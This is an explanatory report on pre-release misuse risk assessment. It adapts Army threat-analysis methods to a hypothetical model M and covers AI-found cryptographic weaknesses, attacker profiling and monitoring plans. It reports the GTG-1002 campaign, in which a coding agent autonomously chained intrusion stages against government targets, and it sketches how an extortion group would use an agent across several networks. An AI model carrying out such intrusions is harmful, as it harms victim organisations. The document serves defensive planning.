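In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the terrain itself hasn't changed, but somebody now knows a way through it. This is like discovering a tunnel under a defensive line, and the Army warns that a commander who doesn't know about underground routes will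 fail to consider some of the enemy's options.

Until recently, analysts had reason to treat cryptography as a secure obstacle. Guo and colleagues left attacks on it out of their 2025 review because they considered them beyond AI's capabilities at the time. By July 2026 that was no longer true. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The weaknesses announced in December are in cryptography that people rely on now, although US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

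The environment will adjust to the discovery at several speeds. The researchers' knowledge changed at once. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which doesn't share these weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Some equipment will take longer. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the US National Security Agency's warnings that some devices bought today may be impossible to secure later and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If adversaries learn to break the encryption, new standards will not protect the messages they have stored.

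Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms, and should not rely on any single one. For the same reason, the team should record in its effects matrix how long defenders would need to replace each obstacle, as well as how strong the obstacle is.

A release team also needs to decide in advance how to respond if a test finds something like this. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods. M's environment statement assumes that nobody will steal the model's parameters, but after such a discovery the team would need to protect the test records as well. It would also have to redo every row of the matrix that relied on the broken obstacle,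 even if the chief executive decided never to release M.

### Attackers or defenders

Guo and colleagues expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term. They divided a cyberattack into seven steps and rated the evidence of AI's effect on each, using a four-level scale from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. Most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research settings, but AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale. Studies reported rises of 135 per cent in social engineering and 260 per cent in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, though those figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Defenders were using AI to detect threats, but much less to prioritise and fix flaws.

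The review acknowledges that it has limits. Most reports of real attacks describe the final damage but not the procedure, which makes it hard to see how AI contributed to a particular step. The review's account of model capabilities is also out of date. In the tests it summarises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed at the level of a cybersecurity practitioner and below that of an expert, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously.

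Much of the newer evidence consists of warnings. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners estimated that AI-enabled attacks were months away and urged organisations to use AI to strengthen their defences. Two months later, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" in which to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). But in a passage quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the companies also describe AI as already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. The agencies and companies are well informed, but some of the companies sell the models in question, and forecasts of more attacks don't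 measure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

A single verdict on whether AI codebreaking helps attackers or defenders may be misleading, because the answer can depend on whether the cryptography is already in use. After the attack on HAWK, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued, in a comment reposted by Willison (2026), that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all of them. The world is choosing its new standards now, so researchers can reject a weak candidate before anyone depends on it. When cryptography is already in use, defenders have to find and replace it everywhere, while an attacker may need only one system they missed.

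Repair speed matters in a similar way for ordinary software flaws. A simple measure of a target's exposure is the time the target takes to fix a flaw minus the time an attacker takes to exploit it, both counted from the day the flaw becomes public. On day 12, security agencies tell M's team that large companies typically fix serious flaws in 15 days and hospitals in 60. Suppose attackers need 20 days with existing tools and would need 5 with M.

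| Target | Exposure before M | Exposure after M |
|---|---|---|
| Large company that uses M to cut its repair time to 4 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Large company that still takes 15 days | 0 days | 10 days |
| Hospital that still takes 60 days | 40 days | 55 days |

The same release leaves the first company no worse off but exposes the hospital for another 15 days. The Army similarly notes that terrain rarely favours one type of operation across a whole area. So far, there is better evidence that attackers gain a short-term advantage against targets that repair slowly than there is for any general claim about AI.

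Developers can try to influence the timing. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and planned to limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. Guo and colleagues had recommended giving defenders this kind of early access. Early access can help only if defenders use the time to fix their systems, and hospitals may be the least able to do so.

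### The effects matrix for Model M

By day 12, M's team has answers to most of the questions in its environment statement. The sales team has found 150 API customers who resell access. The engineers report that they can see the coding agent's requests and any output it sends back to M, but not what its programs do afterwards. The matrix below covers only the cyber map. Its last column is based on the Army's idea of critical values, so that the team knows when to redo a row.

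| Aspect | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders | Redo the row if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Can run the agent's programs out of the developer's sight; a slow campaign outlasts the 30-day logs | The developer can link suspicious requests made within the same month | The developer changes what it logs or how long it keeps it |
| Avenues of approach | Banned users can return through 150 resellers or switch to open-weight models | The developer can set conditions for resellers, but not for other models | A comparable open-weight model appears |
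| Key terrain | One flaw in a shared email, cloud or update service reaches many victims | One repair to that service protects all of its customers | M finds a serious flaw in such a service |
| Obstacles | Hospitals' 60-day repair time leaves a long opening | Large companies may keep up if they use M for repairs | The outside test puts the time to exploit a flaw below 5 days |
| Cover and concealment | Requests resemble those of security professionals, especially among the many new accounts in launch week | Verified accounts for professionals would make other requests easier to judge | New accounts exceed 50,000 a day |
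| Civil considerations | Hospitals and small councils have few security staff, and fewer on public holidays | National agencies can pass on warnings quickly | The release date falls within a week of a major holiday |

The factors in several rows interact, as the slope and the forest did. Short log retention and resellers are each a modest problem, but when both are present, a patient attacker who works through a reseller could be almost impossible to trace. The team recommends keeping logs for 90 days and requiring resellers to give each user a separate identifier. It can make both recommendations before it knows who the attackers are likely to be.

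## Profiling the people who might misuse the model

Short-lived logs and unchecked resellers matter only if somebody takes advantage of them, so in step 3 the staff works out who might, what they can do and how they prefer to do it. The U.S. Army warns against overlooking a capability that the enemy then uses, and against wasting time planning for capabilities the enemy doesn't have. A developer can make the second mistake by restricting a model for every customer to prevent an attack that nobody could carry out.

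### Drawing the threat without its surroundings

The Army sorts threats into three kinds. Regular threats are the armed forces of states, irregular threats include insurgents, terrorists and drug cartels, and hybrid threats combine the two. In one example, a country secretly supplies another country's military through professional smugglers who work only for money. States and terrorist groups also sometimes use criminals as surrogates in cyberattacks, so a gang may have more money behind it than you would expect from its record.

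For each threat, the staff fills in a standard list of characteristics, including organisation, equipment, location, strength, tactics, sources of support and past operations. Size alone is a poor guide to capability, because a large force may have low morale or too few trained crews for its weapons. For irregular threats, analysts also study individuals, including leaders, trainers and family members.

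The staff uses this information to build what the Army calls a threat model, which is narrower than what AI developers mean by the term. It has three parts: a threat template, a description of the threat's tactics, options and peculiarities, and a list of high-value targets. The template shows how the threat would arrange its forces, including the distances and order, without yet accounting for the environment. Analysts can draw a template for a kidnapping as well as for a tank attack by looking for patterns in earlier cases. In cyberspace, the Cyber Kill Chain can serve as the template because it doesn't refer to any particular network.

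For a model release, leaving out the environment means describing what a group would do if the model answered every request and nobody monitored its use. Analysts leave out the safeguards because these are the part of the environment the developer is most likely to change. If they start with the current filters in place, they will mostly record what the group does now. A template without these constraints lets them test each proposed safeguard against the same group.

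The description of options covers what the threat will do if its plan starts to fail, and what it will do afterwards. A force whose attack is failing might commit its reserves, then switch to a hasty defence. Peculiarities are the threat's particular strengths and weaknesses, such as a shortage of fuel or armour-piercing rounds.

The staff also writes statements of what the threat can do. In two of the Army's examples, drug smugglers can run three operations simultaneously, and an enemy can establish a prepared defence by 14 May. The number and the date make these statements easier to check than a vague one such as "the gang is sophisticated". Analysts then allow for the threat's present condition. For instance, a terrorist group that normally uses car bombs as a diversion may be short of explosives this month. The Army also advises staffs to look beyond the obvious enemies, since student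 rioters could become a threat during an evacuation.

### Finding the capability a plan depends on

High-value targets, the assets a plan depends on, are more often radars, command vehicles or fuel trucks than the troops who do the fighting. U.S. Army analysts find these targets by thinking through the operation and asking how the threat would react to losing each asset. An asset the threat could easily replace with something else is less valuable than it looks. An asset's value can also change from one phase of the operation to the next.

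For a release team, the high-value target is the model capability that a misuser's plan needs to succeed. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to translate emails and to imitate a manager's voice. If the model refuses to translate, the fraudster can use a free translation service, but if it refuses to imitate the voice and no other tool is good enough, the plan fails. Voice imitation is the high-value target, even if the fraudster makes far more requests for translation.

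The Army has a separate term, high-payoff target, for something whose loss would significantly help its own side's plan. A developer needs this distinction because a capability can be essential to an attacker and still be a bad thing to block, if thousands of customers rely on it. To rank possible targets, the Army can score them from 1 to 5 on six criteria, known together as CARVER. Four of these carry over easily to a model:

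- Criticality: would the plan stop without this capability?
- Recuperability: how long would the attacker need to replace it?
- Effect: what would blocking it do to other users?
- Recognisability: can the developer tell when somebody is using it for harm?

The other two, accessibility and vulnerability, concern whether a force can reach a target and whether it has the means to attack it. For a developer, both amount to whether it can withhold one capability without withholding others.

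### How developers describe threat actors

AI developers already describe some of the people who might misuse their models, but often loosely. Zhang collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve frontier developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives one of the most precise descriptions: a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Microsoft refers to "low-skilled" cyber actors without saying what they can do, and OpenAI mentions "professional hackers" and "terrorists". Anthropic describes actors who might seek such weapons but not those who might carry out cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the actors in either domain.

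These gaps matter because several of the same developers promise realistic tests. OpenAI, for example, wants to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model, but nobody can check whether it does without knowing which attackers it has in mind. Two companies could both report that their models give "low-skilled" people little help, even if one tested office workers and the other computing students. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of this kind, although they have the least chance to correct a mistake after release.

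A common scale would help, such as the five levels of operational capacity that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in a 2024 report on preventing the theft of model parameters. Level 1 covers amateur attempts and level 2 covers professional but opportunistic ones. As Zhang summarises it, a typical level 2 operation is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions such as intelligence agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. The levels rank operations, so the same people can appear at more than one. For example, a capable group of hackers is at level 2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable.

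RAND puts gangs and disgruntled employees together at level 3 because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, though the defences only partly overlap. This grouping makes sense for a security budget but works less well for testing misuse, because an employee who already has a password and a gang that has to steal one need different help from a model.

A higher level doesn't always mean a more feasible attack, either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the same five levels to study the theft of AI research ideas. The experts consulted for the study rated methods that exploit people, such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, as highly feasible at every level.

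### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang proposes describing each actor by six separate attributes, so that a group can rate high on money and low on expertise, or the reverse. Each attribute has five tiers except infrastructure, which has four. The last column of the table shows what each attribute could determine in a test.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it determines in a test |
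|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI | Prompts a model through an ordinary interface | Achieves things the field thought impossible | Whether testers can only write prompts or can also build tools and retrain the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery and innovates | Who takes part and what they know at the start |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution with at least 100 members | Individuals or teams, and one session or several |
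| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Large, permanent facilities | Software, equipment and computing power |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million | Spending limit |
| Time horizon | Less than 24 hours | More than six months | Length of the test and number of attempts |

The financial tiers have the clearest basis because Zhang drew them from what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. The time tiers have a weaker basis because the terrorism data measure preparation before an attack, while the cyber data measure how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang treats both measures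 as rough proxies.

Even with definitions, people can disagree about where an actor belongs. Zhang's first worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher who has barely used AI beyond consumer services. That fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang puts the researcher in the second, which is for people who run their own models. The other example is a criminal group that rents its infrastructure, but Zhang places it in the tier for actors who own and control theirs. Zhang checks the taxonomy against a published list of criteria but doesn't test whether two evaluators would classify the same group alike. M's developer could test this with little effort by having two analysts profile the same group separately and compare the results.

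The six attributes also leave out intent. Two gangs could match on all six even though one wants to sell customer records and the other wants to shut down a hospital. The Army's threat models include objectives and preferred tactics, so a release team should keep those and use Zhang's attributes to describe capacity more exactly.

### From a budget to a number of attempts

An actor's time and money can determine how many attempts a test should allow. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then:

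pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success (p), the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 per cent with five attempts and 99 per cent with 100. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or very dangerous depending on the number of attempts (k). Zhang asks whether five or 100 attempts better reflects an attacker's resources, and few of the twelve policies contain enough detail to answer.

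Suppose a group has 20 days and $5,000 to spend on a model. If each attempt takes a day and costs $100, the group can afford 50 attempts but has time for only 20. The test should therefore allow 20, which gives a 64 per cent chance of success. If the group can run several attempts at once, money becomes the limit, and 50 attempts give it a 92 per cent chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model fails for the same reason every time, the formula exaggerates the danger of repetition. A failed attempt may also alert the victim or lead the developer to close the account. Running all the attempts and counting the successes is better than extrapolating from a few. Testers can record the result of every attempt and report the success rate after 5, 20 and 50 attempts, so that the developer doesn't need a new test if it revises the profile.

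A test can also underestimate attackers by giving the model or the participants too little to work with. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that tests with low limits on text have underestimated attackers. If the actor already knows how to do the first half of a task, testers should give participants that half. Otherwise, participants may fail at a step the real attacker could do without the model.

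### A year of banned accounts

Many of the developers' descriptions rely on skill, but evidence from real misuse gives some reason to doubt that a more skilled person is necessarily more dangerous with a model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. From the larger set of banned accounts, the researchers chose those with enough detail to map onto the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised what each account had done and recorded 13,873 observations of attack techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

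They then gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points: the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about the account.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points: how far the model could enable the harm, and the risk of the interface. Agentic coding tools and the API score highest.
- Impact, up to 30 points: actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and automated safety classifiers.

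Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. If somebody uses a model to write working malware, the account still gets a substantial score even if investigators have found no victim yet. The drawback is that the score indicates how much attention the account deserves but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

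Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69 per cent used the model to develop attack tools, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of its most heavily weighted activities.

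The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are moving from preparation to live operations. As evidence, they report that account discovery, which usually takes place after a break-in, became 8.9 per cent more common, while the development of attack tools fell by 12 per cent. They accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. More capable models could also have raised the scores without any change in the users, because the vulnerability part depends on what the model can do. The shift towards live operations is plausible, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers also list growth in the total number of attackers among their findings, but a selected set of banned accounts can't establish this.

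### What the study means for profiles based on skill

Guru and colleagues tested whether skill predicted risk by removing it from the score and comparing it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The typical account used 16 techniques, which the researchers think might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

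The highest-scoring case is the clearest illustration. An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, which it calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and scored 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way its operators connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary security tools. The agent carried out one stage after another and decided for itself what to examine next. People set the overall direction and ordered the final removal of data. ATT&CK has no category for this kind of autonomous chaining, so a profile that only lists techniques would miss it. (Whether the model itself should count as an actor is a separate question.)

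Skill may matter more than the measured correlation suggests. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, but an expert may write short, plain prompts, and some of the tool use reflects Claude's ability rather than the user's. Such errors usually weaken a correlation. If half the variation in the grades were error, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.40 (0.28 divided by the square root of 0.5).

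The sample could also distort the result. The most skilled attackers may have avoided detection. If investigators tend to notice an account because its user is obviously skilled or because the harm is serious, the sample will include few users who are both unskilled and harmless, which would make skill and harm look less closely related than they are. Anthropic's automated systems helped both to find the accounts and to score them, so anything those systems fail to detect could be missing from both the sample and the scores.

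Guru and colleagues also didn't measure uplift, which would require a comparison group, although they describe skill as a weak predictor of it. Their study is good evidence that a developer shouldn't dismiss an account because its user seems unskilled, but weaker evidence about how much a model helps novices compared with experts.

The most useful step in profiling is probably to separate skill at breaking into networks from skill at building software around a model. A person may have little of the first but be good at the second, and Zhang's taxonomy already treats them as different attributes. A profile should also state which stages of an attack the actor wants the model to perform and how much of the work runs without a person. Even skill with AI may become less informative if people can buy or copy software that others have built.

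### Model M's extortion group

M's team chooses a criminal group that steals data from small firms and demands payment to keep it private. Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report includes a real case of cybercriminals using AI coding agents to scale up data extortion. The team sends the outside testers a draft profile on day 1, because their test starts on day 2, and completes the profile on day 14.

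The abuse team links 45 of the 900 accounts it closed last year to data extortion and believes eight groups ran those 45. Because these are only the groups it caught, the analysts also interview two companies that help victims of extortion. Two analysts then grade the groups' skill without seeing the grades from the developer's own model.

| Item | Profile | Basis | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
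| Objective | Steal data from firms with fewer than 50 employees and demand payment | Abuse records and interviews | A practice network like a small firm's |
| Skill with AI | Connects models to its own tools; third tier | Six of the eight groups did this | Testers can build tools around M but can't retrain it |
| Domain knowledge | One member can plan a break-in and the others follow instructions; second to third tier | The two analysts disagreed | Participants with basic security training |
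| Organisation | Five people with an informal leader; second tier | Interviews | Small teams, over several sessions |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers and public software; lowest tier | Abuse records | Public tools only |
| Money | $20,000 per campaign, including $5,000 for AI; second tier | Rough estimate from interviews | $5,000 limit |
| Time | 20 days per firm; third tier | Interviews | Results after 20 attempts, and after 50 in case the group runs several at once |
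| Automation | A member approves each step, but the group wants an agent to work alone | Two of the eight groups had tried this | Record how often a person has to intervene |

In the threat template, M answers every request and nobody monitors the group. The group chooses a firm, breaks in, looks for valuable files, copies them and demands payment. If the firm refuses, the group sells the data and moves on to another. Its main peculiarity is that only one member can work inside a victim's network. In the capability statement, the team writes that the group can extort two small firms a month with existing tools. The group would hope to reach ten a month with M working in several networks at once.

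The team then considers what would happen if M refused each kind of help.

| What the group wants from M | If M refuses | Time to replace it | Effect on other users | Can the developer recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing demands for payment | Members write them | Hours | High, because the requests resemble business letters | Rarely |
| Sorting stolen files | Members read the files, which takes longer | Days | High, because lawyers and auditors do similar work | Rarely |
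| Working inside several networks at once | The group goes back to two firms a month | Months | Moderate, because security testers need it but can verify who they are | Often, from the agent's requests and the output it sends back |

Working inside several networks is the high-value target, and the developer could block it with tolerable downsides. Blocking it would stop the group's expansion but not the two thefts a month it can already carry out. The benefit may last only until a comparable open-weight model appears.

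## Working out and ranking courses of action

The profile of the extortion group describes what its members would do with M if nothing stood in their way. In step 4, the staff works out which plans are still open to the group given its environment. The U.S. Army introduces this step with an example based on *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of a young British officer in the Boer War. The officer has 50 soldiers and must hold the only river crossing that wheeled traffic can use. A Boer intelligence officer tells his commander what the British might do, starting with the most likely course.

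The British officer might leave the crossing undefended until the next day, because he is inexperienced and may not expect the Boers so soon. He might dig in just across the river, or fortify the village that overlooks it. He might also put his men in the riverbed, with only a small outpost in the village. This last option breaks every rule of British doctrine, but the intelligence officer lists it because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. He then asks for scouts to check the riverbed and the village.

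In Swinton's story, the British officer finally holds the crossing from the riverbed, after losing it several times in his dreams. If the Boer had left the riverbed off the list, nobody would have had a reason to look there. A release team could easily make that mistake by listing only what criminals did with the previous model.

### The eight substeps

The Army divides the work on courses of action into eight substeps:

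1. Identify the threat's likely objectives and the end state it wants.
2. Determine which functions it must perform to get there.
3. Determine what it could use to perform each function.
4. Identify the full set of courses of action.
5. Evaluate the courses and put them in order.
6. Develop each course in as much detail as time allows.
7. Identify the high-value targets for each course.
8. Identify what information to collect first for each course.

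Different kinds of threat have different objectives. A regular army usually works to a timetable, but irregular groups often respond to events. For example, insurgents who want people to rely on them for security may time their attacks for when patrols and convoys pass. M's extortion group might similarly wait for a public holiday, when its victims have fewer staff at work.

The Army warns that familiar military terms such as "commander" and "mission" can bias the analysis of irregular threats, so the staff may need to replace them. M's team should be careful with these terms too, because a five-person gang with an informal leader may not have a settled plan.

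### Functions before performers

The second and third substeps rely on functional analysis, in which analysts ask what must happen for a plan to succeed before asking who or what will do it. The action function achieves the objective. Enabling functions make that possible, for instance by breaching an obstacle, tying down reinforcements or keeping watch. The lookout might be an infantry platoon with thermal sensors in one battle and a civilian with a mobile phone at a third-floor window in another, and an analyst looking for platoons would miss the civilian.

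The same asset can also perform different functions in different plans. If an enemy wants to destroy a city, a weapon of mass destruction performs the action function. If the enemy wants to seize the capital and uses the weapon elsewhere to draw the defenders away, the weapon only enables the plan. Likewise, a convincing email may be almost the whole attack for a fraudster who asks an employee to transfer money, but an extortion group may use it only to gain access.

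Functional analysis suits AI misuse because a model can replace a person in one function and be useless in another. M's team estimates how many firms a month the extortion group can handle at each stage, because an overall judgement that M is "as good as a junior hacker" would hide that difference.

| Function | Who performs it now | Firms a month now | Firms a month with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and getting in | Several members | 12 | 30 |
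| Working inside networks | One skilled member | 2 | 10 |
| Sorting files and writing demands | Several members | 8 | 40 |
| Collecting and laundering payments | An outside money launderer | 4 | 4 |

The slowest function limits the whole operation. M removes the limit set by the group's one skilled member, but the launderer can still handle only four firms a month. The group's output would therefore double, but the group would need more help with the money to reach the ten it hopes for. An analyst who tested only M's skill inside networks would expect a fivefold increase.

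The U.S. Army's manual on analytic techniques, *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), describes a way to use this kind of result. Analysts list what the threat must be able to do, what it needs in order to do it, and which of those needs are vulnerable. In the manual's example, the enemy's aircraft can fly only by day, so friendly forces have an opportunity to attack at night. In the case of the extortion group, the launderer may be as good a target as anything M does. The developer can't act against the launderer, but police and banks can, which is a reason to share the analysis with them.

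### Which courses belong on the list

The Army requires each enemy course of action to pass the same five tests it uses for its own plans, and the staff must apply them from the enemy's point of view.

| Test | Question | A course for the extortion group that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Does the threat have the people, money and time? | Training its own equivalent of M on a budget of $20,000 |
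| Acceptable | Would the threat think the gain worth the cost and risk? | Extorting a member's own employer, which would lead police straight to the group |
| Suitable | Would the course achieve the objective? | Destroying a firm's files without keeping a copy to sell |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other courses? | The same theft with emails in another language |
| Complete | Does it cover the operation from beginning to end? | Stealing files with no way to collect payment |

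Acceptability is the easiest test to misapply, because analysts may assume that the threat shares their own values and attitude to risk, which *Intelligence Analysis* calls mirror-imaging. A well-trained British officer might have rejected the riverbed, but the Boers were facing an inexperienced one. Similarly, M's analysts shouldn't reject a course just because a careful criminal would avoid it.

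For each remaining course, the staff must state who will act, what they will do, and when, where, how and why. "When" means the earliest time the action could begin, so the defenders must be ready by then. The staff then turns the threat template into a situation template by adjusting it to actual conditions. For example, an enemy may prefer to place its positions 1 to 1.5 kilometres apart, but the ground may force it to spread them further. Similarly, identity checks may lead the extortion group to use a reseller, even if it would prefer to open its own account.

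The analysts play each course through to success or failure, noting where the threat would have to change its approach. They rarely have time to do this fully for every course. The Army suggests drawing overlays for at least the most likely and most dangerous courses. The staff can use just a written statement and a list of high-value targets for the others.

In a 2019 article in the Army's Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin, Major Matthew Fontaine describes how his brigade dealt with the shortage of time during a 2018 exercise in Louisiana. The staff had 12 hours for its first analysis and only two for a later one, so it wrote a range of enemy courses of action before its orders arrived. When the orders showed the enemy would begin by defending, the staff discarded the half that covered enemy attacks and spent its 12 hours refining the rest.

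Fontaine's team gave each course of action a memorable title, put it on a single slide and left out minor details. It also wrote a "failure option" for what the enemy would do if it couldn't achieve its aim. Fontaine found that the preparation saved time, but doesn't compare the courses with what the opposing force did. A developer could copy the method with fairly little effort by drafting courses while a model is still in training.

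### Most likely and most dangerous

The staff numbers the courses from most to least likely. The Army generally expects an enemy to prefer the course that offers the greatest advantage for the least risk, but it accepts that an enemy may take risks and that nobody can predict its choice. The staff separately labels one course "most dangerous", which may also be the most likely. Both the ranking and the label can change with the friendly plan.

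The commander then approves a plan that works best against the most likely course, with contingency options in case the enemy chooses another. Rector, a U.S. Army major, criticised an earlier version of this process because it often based plans on what the enemy was predicted to do instead of what the enemy could do. He also identified a "Catch-22" in which the operations planner wants a prediction of the enemy's course before writing a friendly plan, but the intelligence planner wants a friendly plan before making that prediction.

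Developers face the same circularity. M's team can at least start with the company's current release plan, then revise the courses of action for each alternative.

Planning against the most likely course suits a model release less well than it suits an army. An army with too few troops to defend everywhere can plan for the most likely attack and move its reserve if it has guessed wrong. Its enemy must usually commit most of its force to one course, but a developer faces many groups at once, and they could be pursuing every course on the list in the same week. For a developer, "most likely" therefore often means "most common", and preparing for the most common misuse does not stop the rare kinds.

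Courses of action also differ greatly in the damage they would do. A course that is a thousand times less likely than another still deserves more attention if it would do ten thousand times as much damage. A contingency plan helps only if there is time to use it. M's developer can withdraw the model within a day, which may be soon enough to stop a slow campaign but not a fast one. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release. In either case, most of the losses would fall on people who had no say in the release.

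A developer that planned only against the most dangerous course might never release a capable model, even to the hospitals and software companies that need help with repairs, because analysts can nearly always imagine something worse. *Intelligence Analysis* suggests a more disciplined approach to unlikely disasters. Analysts define the outcome, describe one or more plausible routes to it, and look for triggers that could make it more likely. They then choose indicators for each route and identify what could prevent the worst result. The manual also warns that decision-makers may ignore an event once someone tells them it is improbable.

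A reasonable compromise is to organise everyday monitoring around the most likely courses of action but judge the most dangerous one by how quickly the developer could stop it. If the developer could probably stop it after the first warning signs, a contingency plan may be enough. Otherwise, the safeguard has to be in place before release. Under this compromise, some of the Army's rule still applies to hosted models, but very little of it applies to open-weight ones.

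### From courses to a monitoring plan

During its initial analysis, the staff can't know which course the enemy will choose, but it can decide what to look for. The Army's list of attack indicators includes the enemy clearing lanes through its own obstacles, which usually happens immediately before an attack. Other signs are ambiguous. Increased radio traffic may mean that an attack is coming or that the enemy is faking one, and radio silence may conceal a real attack.

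The staff compares the courses to find where and when they would look different. It looks for indicators in those places, called named areas of interest, which are much smaller than the area of interest that contains them. A ransom note does little to distinguish M's extortion courses because it would appear in all of them. A single user's agent working inside five unrelated companies is much more informative. For a developer, a named area of interest might be a type of request, a group of resellers or a source of reports from victims.

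The event template shows these areas on a map, with the times when activity could occur and the points where the enemy would have to make a decision. The event matrix is an accompanying table that lists the indicators to expect in each area and when to expect them. The absence of expected activity can also be an indicator. If an enemy should have reached a bridge by noon and hasn't, it may have taken another route.

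The staff turns the matrix into a plan by assigning people to watch. In one of the Army's examples, units look for enemy troops moving into defensive positions from 48 hours before an operation until two hours after it starts. Some units have the main responsibility and others serve as alternates. The staff also marks the commander's decision points. Without these, a developer with a good list of warning signs could still spend a week arguing about who can suspend a reseller.

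The timing of each decision point depends on how much warning the indicator gives. Suppose a group needs five days to get from its first suspicious requests to a break-in. If M's analysts need two days to confirm the pattern and the developer needs one day to restrict M, the analysts have to notice the pattern within two days of the first requests. They therefore have to check for it at least every two days, since a weekly review could find it too late to restrict M before the break-in.

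*Intelligence Analysis* warns against reaching a conclusion from a single indicator, partly because the enemy may be trying to deceive. Security testers can also look much like criminals. But waiting for a second indicator takes time. A developer can reduce this problem by letting one indicator trigger an investigation or a brief restriction on one account, and requiring more evidence before restricting a whole product.

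### Sharing threat intelligence

Each developer can monitor only its own customers, and a group that one company bans may open an account with another the next day. Developers therefore have good reason to share what they find. They publish some of it, as Anthropic did with its study of 832 banned accounts. But criminals can read public reports too, so those reports are a poor place to give details of a method that still works.

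In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share such information privately. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They can share information about flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats of unauthorised access to models or tampering with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as profiling threat actors, designing evaluations and planning incident responses.

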